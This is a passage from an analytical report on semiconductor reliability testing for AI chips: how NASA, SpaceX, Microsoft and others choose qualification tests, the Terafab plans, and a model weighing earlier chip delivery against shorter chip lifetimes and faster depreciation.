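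Estimates of the share affected depended on how people ran the chips. Alderon Games, a developer that used them in servers, said that nearly all of its processors eventually failed. Puget Systems, which builds workstations with more cautious power settings, reported failure rates no higher than those of some other recent processors. Neither is a representative sample, but the difference is what one would expect if operating conditions caused the failures. Intel also acknowledged a separate manufacturing fault that oxidised vias in some early 13th-generation chips. It said it had fixed this in 2023 and that few of the crash reports were related to it.

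Qualification shows how long a chip lasts under its mission profile, and these chips ran outside theirs. Intel was responsible for both the chip design and the firmware, so having both in one company did not prevent the problem. A self-supplying actor could guard against a similar mistake by ageing some samples in finished servers that run the production firmware and recording the voltage the chips actually receive. This costs little if the servers already exist.

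### What the escaped faults can measure

All of these chips had gone through their makers' full programme, so the cases show what standard tests miss, but they don't give a failure rate for untested chips. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many faults qualification catches before a chip goes on sale, and makers seldom publish that number. The cases are also a biased selection, since outsiders heard about them mainly because they were expensive and involved many customers.

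The Intel faults came from the design or its operating settings, and Nvidia's seems to have come from the choice of materials, so testing more samples under the same conditions would have done little. Testing under different conditions, such as with the real firmware, real cooling and real cycles of load and idling, might have helped a lot. An actor that has dropped some of the oven tests could use the freed engineers and equipment to test under these conditions.

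An escaped fault would also affect a self-supplying actor differently from Nvidia and Intel, which paid to repair machines and to keep their customers' goodwill. The actor has no warranty claims, but it bears all the lost computing itself, and its whole cluster may contain the same fault. Intel had other chipsets to sell in February 2011, whereas an actor with a single design might have no other chips to run.

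### Parts that work for ten minutes

The clearest argument for dropping long-life tests comes from rockets. *Commercial Parts Technology Qualification Processes* (Cooper, 2013), a study for NASA at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes how SpaceX justified using ordinary plastic-packaged chips in its flight termination system, which destroys a rocket that goes dangerously off course. The mission lasts 8 to 10 minutes, so shock, vibration and acceleration matter far more than slow degradation. The plastic packages weigh about a third as much as brittle ceramic military ones and tolerated more than ten times as much shock in tests.

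SpaceX still planned to use qualified parts. It would choose ones that already met an aerospace standard or the car industry's AEC-Q100, which includes a 1,000-hour operating-life test, so the supplier would already have done the long-life testing. SpaceX also planned to buy dedicated lots, screen every part and test samples from each lot. It chose parts rated from −40 to 125°C for equipment that would be exposed to −34 to 71°C.

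The ten minutes are only the powered part of the mission. SpaceX proposed to allow up to three years between a part's manufacture and its assembly onto a board, followed by five years of service. The part is switched off for most of that time, when the main dangers are moisture and tin whiskers, thin metal hairs that grow from tin-plated contacts and can cause shorts. The company planned to keep parts in dry packaging and replace the drying agent every two years. It coats its boards with a layer about 0.05 millimetres thick, relying on an experiment at NASA's Goddard centre in which no whisker had broken through such a coating after 11 years. It also offered to submit a risk report on each tin-plated part to the launch range, an outside party, for approval.

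Very little of this argument applies to AI chips. A training chip that runs for a year operates more than 50,000 times as long as a flight termination system, which is long enough for electromigration and transistor ageing to matter. But SpaceX's method does apply. The company worked out which failures the mission's conditions could cause and matched the evidence to those failures.

### How NASA and JPL choose their tests

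NASA's guidance for plastic-packaged chips, also from Goddard, calls for different evidence depending on how much risk a mission accepts. The table compares it with JEDEC's default plan.

| Requirement | NASA, low-risk mission | NASA, medium-risk mission | JEDEC default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-life test at 125°C | 22 parts, 1,500 hours | 22 parts, 1,000 hours | 231 parts, 1,000 hours |
| What a clean life test shows at 90% confidence | Fewer than 10% would fail | Fewer than 10% would fail | Fewer than 1% would fail |
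| Temperature cycles, −55 to 125°C | 22 parts, 500 cycles | 22 parts, 200 cycles | 75 parts, 700 cycles |
| Burn-in | Every part, 240 hours idle and 240 hours running | Every part, 240 hours idle and 240 hours running | Left to the maker |

A mission that accepts more risk saves 500 hours, or three weeks, on the life test but still burns in every part for 20 days. This reverses the usual commercial balance between life testing and burn-in, and it makes sense for a buyer that needs a few parts and can't replace them. NASA needs only 22 samples because they come from the same lot as the parts that will fly, and because burn-in removes weak parts from the rest of that lot.

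NASA also allows burn-in at lower temperatures if it lasts longer, with 445 hours at 105°C, 885 at 85°C or 1,560 at 70°C instead of 240 hours at 125°C. All four schedules are equivalent under the Arrhenius equation with an activation energy of 0.4 eV. If NASA had used the usual 0.7 eV, the burn-in at 70°C would have to last about 6,300 hours. A low value suits defects in insulators, but it means that NASA counts 240 hours at 125°C as only about 65 days at 70°C. An actor that borrows NASA's schedule should expect it to catch failures in the first months of use and few later ones.

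JPL runs its own missions and has changed Goddard's list in several places, mostly on the basis of its own records:

- It drops both humidity tests, because their conditions are very far from anything a part meets during assembly or in space. A failure there, in JPL's view, says little about parts that people have handled properly.
- It drops the short series of temperature cycles that Goddard uses as a screen. JPL had test data with no failures in the first 100 cycles, and since cycling damage accumulates, a few cycles use up life without removing weak parts.
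- It finds X-ray inspection for displaced wires unnecessary, having never found a part that failed it.

In return, JPL engineers plot each part's electrical measurements and remove outliers, even those within the datasheet's limits. They also compare the measurements from before and after burn-in and the life test. Makers often set datasheet limits wide so that more chips pass, and a part can therefore drift a long way and still count as good. A self-supplying actor would have all of its fab's measurements and could do this more thoroughly than JPL can with purchased parts. The analysis takes almost no calendar time.

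Other organisations drop tests for weaker reasons. The Southwest Research Institute, which does most of this additional screening for NASA projects, told Cooper that project boards sometimes waive a requirement, particularly when the laboratory has trouble making the measurement. At the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, engineers sometimes had to guess the limits for radio chips because the maker had not specified them over the full temperature range, and whether a part had failed burn-in could become a matter of opinion. An organisation with no outside customer would also be tempted to waive difficult tests, probably more often, because they delay the schedule.

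Medtronic, which makes heart implants, selects tests by failure mechanism. It considers corrosion insignificant inside a sealed implant, and it generally doesn't worry about electromigration in heart devices because the currents are so low. It watches leakage current closely, since a small increase can drain the battery. Medtronic also gives an example of how a mission profile can go wrong. SRAM draws much more standby current below about 10°C, a temperature a chip may reach in transit but not inside a human body, and one battery-powered pacemaker had many failures after shipment. A mission profile therefore has to include what happens to a chip before it is in use.

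### Why Microsoft makes its tests harsher

Microsoft designs the Maia AI processor and the Cobalt general-purpose processor for its own data centres, so it resembles a self-supplying actor more closely than a space agency does. *From Lab to Data Center* (Paul, Talacka and colleagues) describes how the company qualifies them. Microsoft runs HTOL under stress beyond JEDEC's conditions, using custom boards designed for high heat loads and test patterns that switch as much of the logic and memory as possible while keeping power low. Engineers monitor voltage, current and temperature throughout and track how far the chips drift. For static discharge and latch-up, Microsoft follows JEDEC's procedures and then tests for additional margin. It also puts memory and logic in a neutron beam to measure errors caused by radiation.

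The description is a short conference abstract by Microsoft employees, with no temperatures, sample sizes or failure counts. "Beyond JEDEC" is also ambiguous, because harsher stress can either represent a longer service life or shorten the test. If Microsoft ran the test at 135°C instead of 125°C, each hour would count for 1.65 hours at the standard temperature, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV. Microsoft could then represent 65% more years of service in 1,000 hours, or finish the equivalent of the standard test in about 600 hours. The abstract mentions simulating multi-year lifetimes in less time, which fits both.

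Even so, the company did not treat its independence from outside chip buyers as a reason to test less. The reasons Paul and colleagues give are that failures in the field could spread into service disruptions across Microsoft's global infrastructure, and that spare capacity uses power and adds support costs. When a chip sold to another company fails, the seller replaces it, while the buyer bears most of the lost work. A company that runs its own chips bears both losses, so it has the same reasons to want proof of reliability that an outside buyer would have.

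This accounts for much of the difference between these organisations. SpaceX could skip evidence of long life because its parts worked for minutes and their suppliers had already tested them for years. JPL could skip humidity tests because its hardware stays dry. Microsoft's chips run for years at high load, and its cloud customers notice when they stop. A self-supplying actor that uses its chips for one urgent training run would fall between these cases. It would need the chips to last for months, and nobody outside would notice a failure, but a chip that computes wrongly could still ruin the run.

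The actor's deadline could push it towards SpaceX's position, provided that it really will discard the chips afterwards. Organisations often keep hardware longer than they planned. If the actor qualifies chips for one year but is still using them in the third, its reliability evidence will cover only the first year.

SpaceX has reached a different conclusion for the AI processors it plans to put on satellites, beginning as early as 2028. Its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, promises extensive testing of computing hardware on Earth to find early-life failures before launch. If hardware fails in orbit, SpaceX intends to move that hardware's work to other satellites with the software it uses for its Starlink network.

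The cost of launch makes screening worthwhile. SpaceX envisages more than 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite. At the $2,700 per kilogram that the prospectus gives for the first Falcon 9, launching each 700-watt processor would cost about $19,000, close to the value of a finished AI package. If SpaceX achieves its goal of cutting launch costs to 1% of their historical average, the figure would fall to about $1,300, and screening would still cost much less. Parts are also hard to replace in orbit. The Next Web notes that operators on Earth swap racks continuously, whereas each replacement in orbit needs a launch, a docking or a robotic servicing mission. SemiAnalysis' *To Boldly Go* also lists recovery from faults that need human intervention among the unsolved problems of orbital computing.

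### Terafab

Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, is the largest planned case of an organisation making its own AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI*, the plant will make chips only for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, the AI company that SpaceX acquired in early 2026. Elon Musk, who runs all of them, has said existing suppliers can't expand fast enough to meet his companies' needs.

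Construction of the $16.8 billion first phase began in October 2026 in Grimes County, Texas, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Planning documents allow for up to four phases and a total of $55 billion to $119 billion, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*. A smaller research facility in Austin comes first. In October, Musk told analysts that he hoped to have a working SRAM test chip there in May or June 2027 and volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. He put "big error bars" on these dates, and he has missed many earlier ones. Peddie, in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*, cites a New York Times analysis of more than 600 of Musk's public predictions and commitments, which found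 that fewer than one in five came true as promised.

Terafab plans to license Intel's 14A process, but Tesla and SpaceX have no experience of making chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* found no disclosed process for the memory that would take up 70% of the planned wafers. In October, Musk insisted that his companies would run the plant. By November, Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Jumps Overnight* was relaying reports of new talks with TSMC, partly about who would control operations. TSMC says it must run any fab it takes part in. If it ran Terafab, it would presumably bring its own qualification rules, and Terafab would lose much of its freedom to set them.

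The published dates leave little room for delays. Processing wafers takes 98 days and each test takes 42, so a fab with a working test chip needs another 280 days to produce its first volume wafers if it waits for every result, or 196 if it runs the tests while processing wafers. There are 458 days from the end of June 2027 to the end of September 2028. A fab that waits would therefore have 178 days to spare, enough for one failed attempt at the process, which takes 170. Dropping the tests would be no faster than overlapping them with wafer processing. The margin is smaller in practice because the process has to move from Austin to the new plant and qualify again there. Licensing an established process would help, since Intel can supply recipes and wear-out data, but Intel can't show that Terafab's machines reproduce them.

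Terafab is also designed for speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion 'TeraFab' chip project*, Musk wants logic, memory, packaging, testing and mask-making on one site, so that engineers can make a chip, test it, change the mask and try again without shipping wafers. Clubic's *Mémoire : l'usine Terafab d'Elon Musk vise la capacité de Samsung en 2032* says the goal is to cut the design cycle from six to nine months to a few weeks. Shipping takes days, whereas processing the wafers normally takes months, so most of that gain would have to come from running small batches through the fab much faster than usual. If Terafab managed it, a 1,000-hour test would take longer than the design cycle, and engineers would have started on the next version, or the one after it, before they knew whether the last one wore out.

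### Running the space chip hotter

Public reports give no lifetime target or qualification plan for Terafab's chips. The closest detail they give is the operating temperature of the D3, one of the two planned chip types, which is for satellites. Tom's Hardware reports Musk's statement that it will run hotter than chips on the ground, to save radiator mass. steve.blog's *TERAFAB Launch on the Moon* (2026) adds that the designers want it to withstand a higher rate of soft errors, which are temporary bit flips caused by radiation. S&P Global's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin* (2026) lists ions, photons and electron build-up among the conditions the chip must endure.

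In a vacuum, a radiator sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Suppose SpaceX raises the radiator from 60 to 90°C and the silicon stays 15°C hotter than the radiator. Each square metre then sheds 41% more heat, so the radiator can be 29% smaller, ignoring the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. The silicon warms from 75 to 105°C and, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, ages 6.4 times as fast.

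The same change makes the standard test far less informative:

| Silicon temperature in use | Use that 1,000 hours at 125°C represent | Test hours for five years of use |
|---|---|---|
| 75°C | 2.1 years | 2,350 |
| 105°C | 4 months | 14,900 |

Simulating five years of use at 105°C with heat alone would take about 20 months. Extra voltage could shorten the test greatly, but the safest evidence would come from the wear-out tests on wires and insulators. The limits set by those tests may already allow for 105°C. TSMC's 65-nanometre process, for example, had to meet its lifetime targets at 110°C for wires and 125°C for insulators. A chip running at 105°C would still have less margin than a cooler one, and its hot spots could exceed the limit.

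Tolerating soft errors doesn't make up for this. A soft error disappears when the circuit writes the value again, while a worn or defective circuit keeps making the same mistake. Running three copies of a calculation and taking the majority answer would catch both, but as The Next Web points out, it triples the hardware. SpaceX gives inference as an example of the work its satellites would do, and inference at least tolerates dead chips well.

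Terafab's other chips go into Tesla's robotaxis and humanoid robots. A failure in one of these could injure someone on the street, and a car's chip has to endure winters, vibration and years of starts and stops. Terafab may therefore need to qualify its car chips more strictly than its satellite chips, even though the same group of companies makes and uses both. NASA's practice is one available model for the space chips. NASA's *Hello Universe* describes JPL putting a new spaceflight processor through radiation, thermal and shock tests and a long series of functional checks.

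### Bitcoin miners and Huawei

Bitcoin-mining chips look like a promising source of evidence, because their owners care about computing per dollar and replace them within a few years. The chips try huge numbers of inputs to a hash function, a calculation that scrambles data, in search of a rare output. The machine's controller needs only one calculation to check an output that a chip reports, while finding even the easiest kind of valid output takes about 4 billion tries on average. A faulty chip that gets 2% of its hashes wrong therefore costs its owner about 2% of that chip's income and harms nothing else. Makers can sell chips with defective sections and set them to run close to the lowest voltage at which they work.

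AI training has no comparable safeguard for the whole calculation, so a mining company's tolerance of bad chips is a poor guide. Reliability data on miners are also scarce and mostly anecdotal. In 2020, owners of the S17 and T17 generation of miners from Bitmain, the market leader, complained about unusually many dead boards, and some blamed heat sinks that had come loose. If they were right, the fault lay in assembly. A long HTOL run on the chip alone would not have found it, but running complete machines for a few weeks might have.

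Huawei comes closer to an AI actor supplying itself. It designs Ascend AI processors, uses them in its own cloud and trains its own models on them, under export controls that keep it from buying the best foreign chips. It also sells them, so it isn't strictly a self-supplying actor. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips, despite on-site help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. That choice would make sense for chips of uncertain reliability, but the newspaper also cited slower connections between chips and weaker software, and it gave no failure rates.

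The production side offers a rough clue. In February 2025, the same newspaper reported that about 40% of Huawei's latest AI dies worked, up from 20% a year earlier. The particles and flaws that kill dies outright also leave others weakened, so a fab with a low yield should expect more early failures among the dies that pass. In the simplest model, fatal flaws fall at random and the yield is

Y = exp(−D)

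where D is the average number of fatal flaws per die. If there is one weakening flaw for every hundred fatal ones (an assumption), the share of passing dies with a hidden weakness is 1 − Y^0.01. That gives 0.9% at a yield of 40% and 0.2% at a yield of 80%. A 100,000-chip cluster with one such die per package would start with about 900 weak chips in the first case and 220 in the second.

Whether Huawei sees anything like this is unknown. The research firm TechInsights has found dies made by TSMC in some Ascend processors, which complicates the question. The calculation still applies to any actor with a new process. Its first wafers will have the lowest yields, and the surviving dies will need the most screening.

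## What earlier chips are worth if they die sooner

An actor whose chips arrive sooner but wear out sooner gets more computing now in exchange for less later. Computing now is usually worth more, because better chips keep arriving and the old ones matter less each year. A simple model shows how much chip life the actor can lose, for a given head start, without ending up worse off.

### Three months against a five-year life

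Suppose the value of an hour's work on a chip falls at a steady yearly rate d, so that after s years it is e^(−ds) of what it was at the start. Adding up those hours gives the chip's total value:

V = e^(−dt) × (1 − e^(−dL)) / d

Here t is the number of years before the chip arrives and L is the number of years it lasts. A chip that starts now and runs forever is worth 1/d, measured in years of work at today's value. The part in brackets is the fraction of that value the chip earns before it dies, and e^(−dt) is the fraction left after the late start. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses the same calculation for computers on satellites and adds the yearly rate of permanent failures to d.

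The comparison is between a chip that arrives now and one that arrives in three months and lasts five years.

If value halves every year, d is 0.7. A five-year chip then delivers 97% of the value of one that never fails, because little value remains after five years. Starting three months later reduces that by 16%, to 81%. A chip that starts now delivers 81% within 2.4 years, so the actor can lose more than half the chip's life and still do as well as if it had waited.

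If value falls slowly, with d at 0.2, a five-year chip earns only 63% of what one that lasted forever would earn, and the three-month wait reduces this to 60%. The early chip needs 4.6 years to match that, so the actor can give up only about five months of life. The early chip starts three months earlier but stops almost eight months before the later one, and each of those last months is worth a little over a third of a month today.

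If value halves every six months (d = 1.4), the wait costs 30%, and the early chip catches up in about ten months.

| d | Time for value to halve | Life needed if the chip arrives three months earlier | Life needed if it arrives six weeks earlier | Chance of a one-year life that cancels a three-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 7% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 years | 3.8 years | 4.4 years | 15% |
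| 0.7 | 1 year | 2.4 years | 3.2 years | 33% |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 10 months | 16 months | None: a one-year life is enough |

A three-month head start is a generous assumption, because skipping the life test on a proven process saves at most six weeks, and saves nothing if the maker runs the test during production. With no head start, a shorter chip life is a net loss for any value of d.

The last column is closer to the choice the actor faces, because the effect of skipping a test on chip life is uncertain. The chips will probably last five years, but there is some chance that they all die after one. At d = 0.4, a three-month head start makes up for a 15% chance of that. An actor using an established foundry's process could reasonably assume a lower risk, but one with a new process of its own couldn't be so confident.

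Random failures also reduce the benefit of getting chips earlier. At d = 0.4, the early chips would break even if failures rose from 1 to about 7 a year per 100 working chips, not counting the training runs those failures interrupt.

### The dispute over how long GPUs stay useful

Investors spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing about a quantity close to d. According to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accused large technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University put a chip's realistic life at two or three years, while cloud companies had typically assumed about six, according to *AI's $400 bn problem* (AFP, 2025).

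In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumed for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate, according to the National Law Review. Meta now uses 5.5 years for most of its servers, and the change cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley (2026), *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued both sides of whether older chips keep their value. According to AFP, he said in March 2025 that nobody wanted the previous generation once Nvidia released its Blackwell chips. In October 2026, according to the Russian trade-press report *Nvidia* (2026), he said that GPUs serve for eight years or more, not the four that people used to expect. Each statement helped Nvidia sell chips at the time, so neither is strong evidence.

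How long chips physically last is the easier part to settle. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats an unnamed Google architect's claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. It also quotes Amin Vahdat, a senior Google executive, as saying that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs still run at full utilisation. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) found that cloud companies retired three older Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, never because they had stopped working. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay runs its GPUs hard for five or six years, then moves them to lighter work for several more.

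AFP also cites a 9% annual failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 run, but Zeoli points out that this figure counts interruptions rather than dead chips. The Titan supercomputer's record is less reassuring. Its 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its depreciation rate of 0.3 a year on Titan. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, which suggests that the original batch had a particular weakness.

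The long lives of the Google, cloud and Jean Zay chips show that a tested chip can outlast its economic use, but they don't show how long an untested chip would last.

### Estimates of d

A company's depreciation schedule can't supply d, because managers choose the schedule. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, separates the price a company paid for a chip from three kinds of current value: what the chip earns inside the business, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same computing would cost today. A self-supplying actor cares mostly about the first of these three values. Outsiders can't see it, so they have to use rents, second-hand prices and the price of new computing instead.

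Zeoli collected rental prices, and *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected second-hand prices. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, measured how much performance a dollar buys and how fast computing capacity grows. The table converts all these figures, and one analyst's estimate from AFP, into yearly rates.

| Measure | Change | d |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of an A100, 2020 to 2026 | $4.10 an hour to between $1.02 and $1.58 | 0.16 to 0.23 |
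| Rent of an H100, summer 2023 to September 2026 | Over $8 an hour to $2.75 | About 0.34 |
| Performance per dollar of new chips, 2023 to 2025 | Up 49% a year | 0.4 |
| Second-hand price of an A100 | Down 84% in just under six years | 0.32 |
| Second-hand price of a V100 | Down 99.4% in just under eight years | 0.65 |
| Analyst's estimate of lost market value | Down 85 to 90% in three to four years | 0.47 to 0.77 |
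| New computing capacity sold worldwide, since 2024 | Up 2.5-fold a year | 0.9 |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2024 and 2025 | Up about fourfold a year | 1.4 |

Rents are probably the best guide, since they are what people pay for a chip's work in a given year. They slightly understate d, because the owner keeps only what remains after running costs. Zeoli puts running costs at about $0.40 an hour for an A100. Subtracting that from each rent raises the A100's d to between 0.19 and 0.30.

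Rents can also rise. Yearly contracts for the H100 fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and had risen to $2.35 by March 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, because computing was scarce. While rents are rising, d is below zero, and an hour at the end of a chip's life is worth more than an hour now.

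Zeoli's estimate for an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 can be used to check the model without assuming a constant d. After running costs, the chip earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, and he assumes about $12,000 in each of the next three. A three-month delay would have lost about $8,100 at the start and added $3,000 at the end, if earnings stayed at that level. The net loss of $5,100 equals about five months of late earnings. Getting the chip three months earlier was therefore worth giving up only about five months of its six-year life, even though rents had more than halved in under two years. The later years kept much of their value because rents then levelled off.

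Second-hand prices overstate d. A buyer pays for all the work a chip has left, so the price falls both because each hour is worth less and because fewer hours remain. With d at 0.2 and a useful life of eight years, a chip would lose 86% of its price by the age at which *DumpsterCluster* found that the A100 had lost 84%. The same correction applies to the estimate AFP quotes from Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson.

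Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figure averages uneven growth, which was only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as Blackwell chips took over. The figure also relies on peak speeds from specification sheets, which don't capture every difference between old and new chips. Ma quotes the research firm Alpine Macro saying that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are therefore pulling ahead faster in that work than their peak speeds suggest.

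The last two rows measure a chip's share of an actor's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a chip's share of the total halved about every six months. Share matters to an actor that cares only about its position relative to rivals. It also matters if each doubling of computing power brings the same benefit, because one more chip is then worth half as much to an actor that already has twice as many. For an actor that values computing power roughly as the market does, a d of 0.2 to 0.4 fits the evidence better. At those values, an early chip has to last 3.8 to 4.6 years to match one that arrives three months later and lasts five years.

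*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that short chip lives matter less than they seem to, because a new data centre typically earns back its cost within a few quarters. Zeoli's H100 earned back its $40,000 cost in about 17 months. At the $2.35 contract rent it would have taken over three years, so a chip that died after 2.4 years would have lost money.

### Output times lifetime

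The model calculates the value of a single chip and assumes the actor can always get another. If fab capacity is the limit, the number of working chips settles at yearly output multiplied by lifetime. A fab that produces 100,000 packages a year can keep 500,000 working if they last five years, but only 240,000 if they last 2.4 years. Starting three months earlier adds a one-time 25,000 packages, while the shorter life eventually leaves 260,000 fewer working for as long as the fab runs at that rate.

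The earlier break-even of 2.4 years can still hold if the actor's own chips keep improving at a rate of 0.7 and every generation arrives three months sooner. The fleet is then smaller but newer, and does the same amount of work. An actor stuck on one process and one design has no improved chips to make up for the smaller fleet.

Shorter chip lives matter less in a fast-growing fleet, because most of its chips are young. Zeoli calculates that if the number of installed GPUs grows 50% a year, 61% of them are no more than two years old, compared with 33% in a fleet that isn't growing. The table assumes that the actor is now adding 100 units of computing a year.

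| Growth a year in new computing | Working computing, five-year lives | Working computing, 2.4-year lives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 240 | 52% |
| 50% | 214 | 153 | 28% |
| 2.5-fold | 108 | 97 | 10% |

The bottom row uses the worldwide rate since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that this growth is slowing further, though they aren't statistically significant. An actor growing that fast would barely notice its chips failing early. It would see the full loss when its growth slowed, and by then all its chips might have the same short life.

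### What replacement takes

Keeping 500,000 packages running takes about 208,000 new packages a year if each lasts 2.4 years, against 100,000 if each lasts five. At the earlier figure of 2,500 wafers per 100,000 packages, that is 5,200 processor wafers a year instead of 2,500, before counting dies that fail. At $20,000 to $40,000 a package, the extra 108,000 packages cost $2.2 billion to $4.3 billion a year.

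Replacements also use packaging capacity and, if each package holds eight memory stacks, about 870,000 more stacks a year. The actor can't reuse the old stacks, because they are fixed inside the dead packages. Memory is already scarce. The Indian Express' *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (2026) describes an internal memo in which Meta reported multi-year supply agreements, including one with Samsung for memory chips. An actor that finds in its third year that it needs twice as many stacks may have to wait behind companies with such contracts.

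Labour is a smaller problem. Assuming two hours of work per replacement and 2,000 working hours a year, 208,000 replacements a year would occupy about 208 technicians, compared with 100 if the chips lasted five years. But moving to a new generation takes more than swapping parts. According to the same memo, adopting the latest GPUs at Meta's scale "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time".

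Gaps between failure and replacement also reduce the working fleet. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives the standard formula for the share of time a part is available:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to replace)

If the actor orders a replacement only when a chip dies, it waits 98 days for the wafer and perhaps four weeks for packaging. At any time, 94% of its places hold a working chip if chips last five years, and 87% do if they last 2.4 years. Ordering replacements in advance avoids this wait, but only if the actor knows roughly when the chips will fail, which it would have learned from the wear-out tests.

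A chip's early failure matters less when electricity is scarce. If a building has no spare power, an old chip uses power that a newer one could use better, and the operator may want to remove it anyway. The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* gives specifications for Meta's own processors, which the company plans to renew about every six months. Meta advertises a 25-fold rise in computing power over the four generations, but that compares 8-bit arithmetic on the oldest chip with 4-bit on the newest. In 8-bit arithmetic the gain is about eightfold, and the newest chip draws more than twice as much power as the oldest.

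The MTIA 500 comes two generations, or about a year, after the MTIA 400. Per watt, it has 18% more 8-bit performance, 76% more 4-bit performance and 112% more memory bandwidth. For an actor short of power, d would therefore be between 0.16 and 0.75, depending on which of these limits its work. If the limit is memory bandwidth, as it often is when a model generates text, replacing chips after two or three years makes sense even if they still work.

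### When many chips wear out together

Chips are harder to replace when many fail at once than when they fail steadily. In the earlier example of a hidden process flaw, about 20,000 of 100,000 chips wore out during the fourth year. A fab sized for five-year lives replaces 20,000 a year, so it would need to double its output. Even if it could do so immediately, the first additional packages would arrive about four months later, after another 7,000 chips had died. A fab already running at full capacity could not catch up while the wear-out continued.

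The orbital data-centre paper weights each shared failure by the fraction of the cluster it removes, and recommends separating things that could fail together, including production lots. An actor could follow this by buying its chips in several batches some months apart. It could then learn from the older chips, but it would give up part of its head start.

### A race of months and a base of years

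An actor that needs computing only for a fixed period can ignore d. If its deadline is a year away, chips that arrive now can work for 12 months, and chips that arrive in three months can work for nine. The early chips do a third more work if they survive to the deadline, and the same amount if they last only nine months. With a six-month deadline, they do twice as much work if they survive, and need to last only three months to match the later chips. Such an actor has no use for evidence about the fourth year, but evidence about the first weeks is very valuable, because it has no time to replace weak chips and a training run that loses a month to wrong results may miss the deadline.

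The danger is that the race lasts longer than planned. The actor can protect itself by ordering a second, fully tested batch at the same time as the first. The first batch then has to last only the months until the second is running. This takes twice as many wafers, which an actor short of fab capacity may not have.

An actor building a lasting base of computing has nearly the opposite interests. Its d is probably 0.2 to 0.4, so it should trade no more than 5 to 14 months of life for a three-month head start, and less if its fab is full and its designs improve slowly. It can also move old chips to lighter work, as Jean Zay does. With d at 0.7, running a chip for eight years instead of five adds only 3% to its value. With d at 0.2, it adds 26%, so an actor short of wafers might want to test its chips for longer than the standard 1,000 hours, so that it can rely on them into their eighth year.
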